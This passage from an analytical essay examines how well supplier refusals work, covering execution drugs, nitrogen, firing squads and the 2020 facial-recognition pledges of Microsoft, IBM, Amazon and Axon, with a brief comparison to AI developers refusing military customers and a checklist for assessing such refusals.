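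In March 2024 The Guardian reported that three of the largest American gas manufacturers, Airgas, Air Products and Matheson, would also not let their nitrogen be used for executions. They acted much earlier in the method's history than the drug makers had, but their refusals achieved less. Nitrogen makes up 78 percent of the air, thousands of workshops and laboratories buy it in cylinders, and anyone can buy a machine that separates it on site. Unlike any gas company, Lundbeck had few customers and, for a time, no competitors, so it could review every order for Nembutal.

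A court did more to restrict nitrogen. In June 2026 an appeals court found that a prisoner might stay conscious for three minutes, which it called "intolerable" given the likely suffering. A judge then barred Alabama from using nitrogen on one prisoner, Jeffrey Lee. In November Alabama executed another prisoner by lethal injection, although he had chosen nitrogen years before, according to the Associated Press's *Indiana carries out the first of 3 US executions* (2026). Alabama had evidently kept or regained access to drugs, so restricting nitrogen did not stop the execution.

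Firing squads need nothing that a supplier could realistically withhold. Five states allow them outright: Idaho, Mississippi, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. Idaho has made shooting its main method. Indiana Public Media's *Indiana's new prison already equipped for firing squads* reported that the federal government adopted firing squads in 2026, partly to depend less on drugs that are hard to obtain. Indiana's legislature narrowly rejected them the same year, but the state had already designed its new prison to accommodate them. Governor Mike Braun asked why Indiana should depend on lethal injection when the drug was so difficult to buy.

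A refusal can push a customer from a product with a few sellers to one with thousands. A company can partly foresee this by listing the substitutes before it refuses and checking how many sellers each has.

### What the execution counts can show

The table gives executions and new death sentences in the United States. Most figures come from *Capital Punishment, 2023* (Snell 2025), a report by the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. The sentencing figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center, whose counts are slightly higher.

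| Year | Executions | New sentences | Year | Executions | New sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 118 | 2018 | 25 | 41 |
| 2010 | 46 | 116 | 2019 | 22 | 36 |
| 2011 | 43 | 84 | 2020 | 17 | 16 |
| 2012 | 43 | 85 | 2021 | 11 | 16 |
| 2013 | 39 | 85 | 2022 | 18 | 17 |
| 2014 | 35 | 70 | 2023 | 24 | 15 |
| 2015 | 28 | 54 | 2024 | 25 | 26 |
| 2016 | 20 | 35 | 2025 | 47 | 23 |
| 2017 | 23 | 38 | 2026 | at least 36 | not yet available |

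In *Alabama executes man for 1991 double murder in last of 3 executions*, Chandler and Fischer (2026) counted 34 executions up to 5 November. The 2026 figure adds Florida's executions of 19 November and 1 December. Texas had also scheduled an execution for 19 November.

Executions fell by more than half between 2009 and 2016, as drug makers were cutting off sales to prisons. The refusals don't explain all of the decline, because it began long before them. Executions had peaked at 98 in 1999, and new death sentences at 330 in 1994. Juries, prosecutors and voters were losing enthusiasm for the death penalty while prisons could still buy whatever drugs they wanted. Several states abolished the death penalty, and the pandemic held down the numbers for 2020 and 2021.

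Texas is the most useful comparison because it never had to stop executions for lack of drugs. It executed 24 people in 2009 and five in 2024, while the other states and the federal government together went from 28 to 20. Texas therefore accounts for 19 of the total drop of 27. A drug shortage can't explain those 19, but it may explain some of the other eight.

The evidence for an effect is stronger within individual states. South Carolina executed nobody for 13 years, then resumed in September 2024 and executed seven men within 14 months, three of them by firing squad. Indiana followed a similar path. Ohio still can't or won't buy execution drugs. It last executed someone in 2018, and its governor has repeatedly postponed other executions because of the supply problem. It had 120 people on death row at the end of 2023.

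Even these comparisons overstate the effect of supply. Politicians eager to resume executions pass secrecy laws and pay high prices for drugs, so a state's access to drugs partly reflects how much its politicians want executions. California had 653 people on death row at the end of 2023, but its governor had suspended executions in 2019, so even an unlimited supply of pentobarbital would not have led to any.

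The recent rise in executions came mostly from Florida, and drug supply isn't the main reason for it either. Florida carried out one execution in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 21 in 2026 up to 1 December, when Fischer and Boone (2026) reported the latest in *Florida carries out 21st execution in a record-setting year for the state*. Executions outside Florida rose from 24 to 28 in 2025, then fell to about 15 in 2026. No new source of drugs helped only Florida. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida's Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025* points out that the state's governor alone decides when to sign death warrants.

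### Does a delay count?

The refusals seem to have delayed executions in Indiana and South Carolina for about a decade, but many of those executions then went ahead. Indiana had eight men on death row at the end of 2023 and has since executed four of them.

But people leave death row in other ways while they wait. In 2023 courts overturned the convictions or sentences of 34 prisoners, and another 30 died of other causes. Those 64 were about 2.8 percent of the prisoners on death row at the start of the year. At that rate, about a third of prisoners would leave death row within 15 years without being executed. The share is probably lower among those closest to execution, because they have used up most of their appeals.

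Politics can also change during a delay. President Biden commuted 37 of the 40 federal death sentences before leaving office in January 2025. In November 2026 California's governor announced that he would commute all 548 in his state. If a shortage postponed a prisoner's execution until such a decision, it helped save his life, but nobody has shown how many prisoners this applies to.

### Did refusals make executions worse?

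Some evidence supports Boynton's charge that opponents of the death penalty made executions crueller by cutting off the drugs. In January 2014 Ohio used midazolam and hydromorphone on Dennis McGuire, who gasped for air and took about 25 minutes to die. That July Arizona gave Joseph Wood 15 doses of the same combination over nearly two hours. Both states had turned to these drugs because they couldn't get better ones.

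Tennessee's attempt to execute Christa Pike on 30 September 2026 is harder to interpret. Staff injected two doses of pentobarbital, each supposed to be lethal, but Pike was still alive and "snoring loudly" (Andone and Levenson, 2026, *Christa Pike survived an execution. What went wrong?*). Officials stopped after nearly two hours. *Tennessee Reviews Lethal Injection Process After Botched Execution* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported that nobody in the modern era of the American death penalty had previously received the drugs and survived. Prison leaders had approved a backup plan in advance, but it also failed, according to *Many states have backup execution plans, but failures still happen* (PBS News, 2026).

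Tennessee's governor ordered an outside review and ruled out another execution that year. The drug may have been weak, or staff may have failed to get it into a vein. If it was weak because the state had to buy from a poor supplier, the case supports Boynton. If the needle was in the wrong place, a full-strength drug from Lundbeck would have failed too. Tennessee withholds most information about its drugs, so it is hard for anyone outside the review to tell which happened.

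In *Secrets of the Killing State* (2025), the law professor Corinna Lain argues that lethal injection was never the reliable medical procedure it appeared to be. States copied an untested combination of drugs from one another and gave the work to people with little training. The record before the shortage supports her. The political scientist Austin Sarat found that about 7 percent of lethal injections up to 2010 went wrong, a higher rate than for hanging, electrocution or shooting.

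Eric Berger has put much of the blame on secrecy. If prisoners and judges can't find out who made a drug or how staff will use it, they can't identify a dangerous plan in advance, and officials have less reason to correct one. This is a strong reply where the danger comes from a hidden supplier, as it may have in Indiana, but a weaker one to the charge that the refusals gave states a reason to hide their suppliers.

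The best-known nitrogen case only partly fits Boynton's account. Alabama had the drugs to execute Kenneth Smith by injection in November 2022, but staff gave up after trying for about an hour to insert the two intravenous lines they needed. His lawyers had proposed nitrogen because the Supreme Court requires prisoners who challenge one method to suggest another. Alabama had authorised the gas in 2018 partly because of trouble with lethal injection, so the refusals may have contributed to that decision, but they did not force the state to use nitrogen on Smith.

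Some substitutions may have reduced suffering. In the three-drug method, the paralytic can hide the pain of a prisoner whose anaesthetic has failed. States that switched to pentobarbital alone no longer use a paralytic. But some experts believe pentobarbital fills the lungs with fluid and makes prisoners feel that they are suffocating. A federal review in 2025 found "significant uncertainty" about whether the drug causes unnecessary pain. Specialists quoted in a later report from the Trump administration said that prisoners lose consciousness before they would feel suffocation.

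Lain and Berger are right that officials are responsible for the methods they choose. But a company that refuses in order to reduce harm must also consider how its customer is likely to respond. Suppose a refusal prevents 10 of 100 harmful uses and makes the other 90 worse. Total harm falls only if those 90 become less than about 11 percent worse on average. For executions, nobody knows how many the refusals prevented, and few people would agree on how to measure death and pain on one scale. The refusals probably spared some prisoners and gave others a worse death, so it is hard to say confidently whether they reduced or increased total harm.

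A company may also refuse because it doesn't want to take part in killing, and that reason holds even if the customer finds a substitute. But because the customer may find one, the company shouldn't tell the public it has prevented executions without evidence.

### Effects on patients

Patients can suffer when a company stops making a drug, as happened with thiopental, or when a foreign government threatens to cut off supply, as happened with propofol. Controls that block sales only to prisons are much safer for patients, as long as the same checks don't delay hospitals' orders.

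Substitution also creates risks for patients. A pharmacy that breaks safety rules may also serve ordinary patients, and Weisheit's lawyers accused Indiana of letting Pharmaneek keep supplying the public because the state needed the pharmacy for an execution. Prisons also hold drugs that hospitals can use. In April 2020 a group of doctors and pharmacists asked states to hand over their execution drugs because hospitals were short of sedatives and paralytics for COVID-19 patients on ventilators.

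Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, warned in 2019 that drug makers might stop selling to the state altogether if it used their products in executions, which would affect people in its hospitals and other public services. He treated this risk to patients as a reason to stop executions. The threat to Missouri's propofol supply had a similar effect, although DeWine was worried about what companies might do, and no government had threatened to cut off Ohio's supply.

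### When rival AI models are close in ability

Indiana took years to replace its drugs. But when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other AI companies were ready to accept them, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. When a company refuses to supply an AI model, the customer mainly loses the time it takes to switch and may have to use a worse model.

Suppose switching takes six months of a five-year programme, and the replacement is 5 percent less useful. The customer loses 10 percent of the programme's value during the switch and 5 percent of the remaining 90 percent afterwards, for a total of 14.5 percent. If it can switch in two weeks to a model that is only 1 percent less useful, it loses less than 2 percent. The refusal's effect is therefore greatest while the company is clearly ahead of its rivals and shrinks as they catch up.

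Released models are the closest equivalent to nitrogen. Once a customer can download a capable enough model and run it on its own machines, it no longer needs any developer's permission. Even if a developer's own model is far better than the released ones, its refusal does little to stop a customer whose task is easy. Sorting through location records, for instance, may not need the best model available.

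The objection about worse executions also applies to military AI, since a military that can't use the most reliable model for choosing targets may use one that makes more mistakes. Anthropic argued that its model wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a customer that ignores this warning and buys a weaker model could kill more people by accident. But the customer could also decide to keep a human in charge because the weaker model makes too many errors. Before refusing, a developer should test how well the available substitutes perform the refused task, since overall scores may not reflect a large difference on that task.

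## A worked assessment: refusals to sell facial recognition to police

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a database of known faces. Police who wanted it in 2020 had far more suppliers than prisons had for pentobarbital. In December 2019, the American standards agency NIST published tests of 189 programs from 99 developers. Many of the programs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces much more often than white ones. Between June 2019 and June 2020, four American companies limited what they would sell to police. Enough time has passed to check how well a careful reader could have judged those refusals at the start.

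### What each company promised

Axon, the main American supplier of police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The board wanted far greater accuracy, and equal accuracy across races and genders, before it would reconsider. It asked Axon not to develop face-matching products for its cameras or for the online service where police store their footage. Axon replied that it would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

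The board did not specify an acceptable error rate, and it could not have enforced one. Axon had created it to give advice, "not to formally approve particular products", so management could reverse the decision on its own. Axon picked the first members and paid each up to $15,000 a year, according to Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It*.

The other three refusals came within four days of each other, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. In a letter to Congress on 8 June 2020, IBM (2020) announced that it no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". It condemned mass surveillance and racial profiling, but it did not define "general purpose" or limit the refusal to police. It set no end date and no condition for returning. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business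 to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that IBM would continue to support existing clients.

Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition service, Rekognition. It made an exception for organisations looking for missing children and trafficking victims. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to "implement appropriate rules", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. It did not promise to keep the moratorium until those rules were in place.

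On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was "a national law in place grounded in human rights" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). Microsoft would decide whether any law Congress passed met that condition.

### How the refusals looked in June 2020

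The cost test starts with what each company was giving up. Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to American police departments, so it gave up no sales. IBM reportedly earned little from the technology. Amazon did have police customers. Andy Jassy, the head of its cloud business, had defended their use of Rekognition that February, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. Axon had no face-matching product to withdraw, but police were its main customers and some of them wanted one.

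The companies' control over their customers also varied. Jassy had admitted in a television interview that Amazon didn't know how many police departments used its facial recognition. Axon designed its own cameras and could leave the feature out.

IBM's announcement sounded the strongest. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the "boldest move yet" by a large technology company. But the words "general purpose" were a reason for caution, because they left room for a system built for one customer.

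Microsoft's condition looked unlikely to be met soon. The police reform bill then before Congress dealt mainly with federal officers' use of facial recognition, so passing it would still have left most local departments unregulated. Amazon's moratorium, by contrast, would end within a year unless the company renewed it. Critics called the moratorium a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

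Axon was harder to rate. It was the only one of the four with an outside board, and refusing cost it nothing in California, which banned facial recognition on police body cameras from 2020 to the end of 2022. But it had left itself free to reverse its refusal, and its customers would probably welcome that.

On this evidence, a reasonable ranking from most to least likely to last would have been Microsoft, IBM, Axon, Amazon.

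### Amazon and Microsoft held on

In May 2021, about three weeks before its moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice". Common Dreams (2021) reported that the company gave no reason. A jury had convicted Floyd's killer four weeks earlier, so resuming police sales would have attracted a lot of attention.

Amazon later described the moratorium more narrowly. The 2020 announcement covered police use of its facial recognition technology. In its 2022 proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before they vote, Amazon said the moratorium covered police departments' use of the "face comparison feature" in criminal investigations. Under the new wording, a police force scanning faces at a peaceful demonstration could argue that the moratorium didn't apply because it wasn't investigating a crime. Added qualifiers were also a sign of erosion in the AI companies'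 policies.

In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. The stated purpose was to find things such as weapons and nudity in images and video. When Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, an Amazon spokesperson replied that it was false to suggest the company had relaxed the moratorium, that Rekognition had many features unrelated to faces, and that nothing in the inventory showed a violation. That may be true, but outsiders can't see which features the FBI uses, and "police departments" may not include the FBI.

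A former employee, Charles Forrest, also alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to British police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Amazon denied breaking its promise, and it does not appear to have formally ended the moratorium.

Microsoft wrote its refusal into its customer terms, which forbid the use of its cloud facial recognition by or for American police departments. From 2022 it also required new customers to apply for access to the service. In 2024 it added a similar rule to the terms for the OpenAI models it hosts. Those terms also barred police anywhere in the world from using the models for live facial recognition on body cameras or other mobile cameras in public places.

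These rules are more specific than what Smith promised in 2020, but they still leave gaps. The American ban names police departments, but emails obtained by the ACLU showed days after the pledge that Microsoft had also tried to sell facial recognition to a federal agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration. Foreign police can still use the technology with fixed cameras. Microsoft may also struggle to notice a breach, since it learned from reporters what an Israeli military unit was storing on its cloud. Congress has not passed the law Microsoft asked for, so nobody knows whether the company would resume sales if that law passed.

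### IBM found an exception in its own wording

In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had won a contract worth about $70 million from the British Home Office to build a biometric matching system for police and immigration officials. The system would match fingerprints at first and later add face matching, which would compare a person's photo with many others in a database.

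IBM said that this was consistent with its 2020 letter because the system was not general purpose and could not process the video needed to pick faces out of a crowd. That is a fair reading of the letter. But in September 2020 IBM had told the US government that comparing one face with many was the kind of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Anyone who took the letter as a promise to stay out of police facial recognition had reason to feel misled.

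IBM gave up little income when it left the facial recognition business, but three years later, applying the same refusal broadly would have meant turning down the $70 million contract.

### Axon lost its board and then began a trial

Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 in May 2022 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place such drones in schools and other public places. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

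Nine of the 12 members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they counted the absence of facial recognition from Axon's products among their achievements. Balsamo (2022) reports in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* that Axon halted the drone plan the same day. The resignations worked as a protest, but they left three members on the board that had set the conditions for facial recognition. A new advisory council replaced the board.

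Axon's refusal lasted another three and a half years. On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of facial recognition on body cameras, which about 50 officers would wear during daylight. The system compared faces with those of 6,341 people police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants, the Associated Press reported. Officers on patrol did not see the matches, which trained staff reviewed later.

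In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Rick Smith (2025) described the 2019 decision as a pause and wrote that the technology had become much more accurate. He also wrote that Axon had been compelled to "halt deployment", although according to the board's report, nobody at Axon was working on a face-matching product at the time. Smith called the trial research rather than a launch, and said its lessons would apply to later tests, including in the United States.

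Axon did not publish results showing that the board's two conditions had been met. It told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. The missing figures matter because even a low error rate can produce many false matches when the software makes many comparisons. Suppose it makes one false match per million comparisons. Checking one passer-by against 7,065 people would then carry about a 0.7 percent chance of a false match, and checking 5,000 passers-by a day would produce about 35 false matches daily.

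The trial did address some of the board's other concerns. The board worried about police using facial recognition to enforce warrants for minor offences, and Edmonton's warrant list covered only serious ones. The board also wanted public debate before police adopted the technology. The city's police commission reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object, but police gave their privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner only on the day of the announcement. The commissioner and the police disagreed about whether the police needed approval first, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

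Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a fault stopped the face matching for a week and that police asked to extend the trial into January. The police were still due to publish a report on the trial in spring 2026.

In October, Axon (2026) announced a new camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20 percent more battery life. The announcement does not mention facial recognition. But the board had noted in 2019 that batteries were too weak for a camera to scan faces throughout a shift, and better hardware reduces that obstacle.

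### The four refusals compared

| | Microsoft | IBM | Axon | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | No sales to American police departments without a national law | No "general purpose" software | No face matching on body cameras "at this time" | No police use for one year |
| Channel control | Customer terms; application for access from 2022 | Stopped general sales but kept existing clients | Controls its cameras, but police can export footage | Customer terms and power to close accounts |
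| Outside enforcement | None | None | Advisory board, without a veto | None |
| Audience | Staff, business customers, campaigners | Staff, business and government customers | Mainly police | Staff, shareholders, campaigners |
| Government pressure | No known threats | No known threats | Demand from police customers | No known threats |
| Available substitutes | Many | Many | Many for stored photos, few for body cameras | Many |
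| Rank in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Outcome | Stands, with more detailed rules | Stands, but IBM took a British police contract | Trial of the refused use after six and a half years | Extended without an end date, then described more narrowly |

### Suppliers that never refused

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, had copied more than three billion photos from social media and other websites by early 2020. It told The New York Times that over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year. Unlike the four companies in the table, it had built its business around selling facial recognition to police, so refusing to supply them would have meant giving up its main market.

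Laws and lawsuits restricted Clearview more than its competitors' refusals did. Clearview left Canada in July 2020 while privacy regulators were investigating it. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. It could still sell to police, except in Illinois, where it accepted a five-year ban.

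Police in Canada also had other suppliers. Edmonton police began using software from the Japanese company NEC at the start of 2022, according to IAPP's *Edmonton police using facial recognition software to help identify criminal suspects*. Three Ontario forces use technology from the French company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. Axon used Corsight's software for its own trial, so it didn't need to develop a face-matching program.

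Body cameras were the exception. Axon dominates the American market, and its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it had "intentionally abstained" from using facial recognition on body cameras to identify people proactively. Axon's refusal therefore probably did more than the other three to prevent a particular police use of the technology. Axon also had the most to gain from abandoning its refusal, because the first large supplier to offer the feature would face little competition. If Axon starts selling it, Motorola will have a stronger reason to follow.

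Other companies can also add facial recognition to footage after an officer has recorded it. In May 2026 the software company VIDIZMO offered police in Johnson City, Tennessee, a system to search Axon footage and data from Flock's roadside cameras "by face, vehicle, or object". Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026) gives a starting price of $127 per user per month. VIDIZMO's chief executive said the company had not yet run facial recognition on Flock footage. Flock says it won't add facial recognition to its devices, but that promise does little to prevent its customers from using the feature if they can buy it elsewhere.

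### What the 2020 ranking got wrong

By late 2026, Microsoft's refusal had lasted best, followed by Amazon's, IBM's and Axon's, in roughly that order. The 2020 ranking was right about Microsoft but far too pessimistic about Amazon, whose one-year limit had looked like a sign that it would soon resume sales. Instead, the deadline forced Amazon to choose publicly between renewing its promise and abandoning it, and renewing was easier.

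The ranking was also too optimistic about IBM, because it gave too much weight to how little IBM was giving up in 2020 and too little to the phrase "general purpose". It placed Axon about right, but partly because a reader would have counted the ethics board in Axon's favour. That was a bad reason, since the refusal outlasted the board and the new council did not prevent the trial.

The four companies form six pairs, and the 2020 ranking put the longer-lasting refusal first in four of them. A random ranking would do at least that well three times in eight. If the British contract counts as a complete reversal, IBM moves to last place and the ranking gets only three pairs right, the average for a random ranking. With so few companies, even a random ranking would get all six pairs right once in 24 attempts.

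The four cases are also a poor sample, chosen afterwards, and cannot prove a rule about which refusals last. Three of the refusals came in the same week in response to the same protests, so they are hardly independent. All four refusals became famous, which makes the companies more cautious about reversing them. Anyone who reconstructs a 2020 judgement today already knows what happened and can choose evidence to fit. A fairer test would rate several dozen new refusals now, publish the ratings and check them in five years.

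### Questions to ask about a refusal

1. Which product, buyer and use does the company refuse? Save a dated copy of the **original announcement** and compare it with the current customer terms. With IBM, the words to question were "general purpose".

2. How much does the company give up, and could that grow? **Annual reports** and public contract databases show past sales. Government tender notices show what buyers want next, including abroad.

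3. What would end the refusal, and who decides whether that has happened? Look for a date or a measurable condition in the announcement, then read any **pending bill** to see whether it would satisfy the condition.

4. Can anyone outside management stop a change? An ethics board's **charter or operating principles** should state who appoints, pays and dismisses its members, and whether the company can ignore them.

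5. Can the company tell who uses the product and for what? Its **customer terms and privacy commitments** show what it may inspect. Interviews with executives sometimes reveal what it doesn't know.

6. Whose anger would hurt the company? The **annual report** usually breaks down its customers, and the proxy statement lists shareholder proposals. Staff letters are useful if they state what the signatories will do.

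7. Could the refused customer punish the company elsewhere? Add up its **government contracts, licences and regulators**, including those of its biggest customers.

8. Who else can supply the same result? **Police purchasing records** name actual suppliers, and NIST's test results list possible ones. Sales emails released under public-records laws may reveal add-ons that bypass the refusal.

9. Has the company changed how it describes the promise? Compare the announcement with later **proxy statements, blog posts and replies to reporters**. Amazon's narrower wording appeared in a document for shareholders, and Axon's "pause" in a post announcing the trial.
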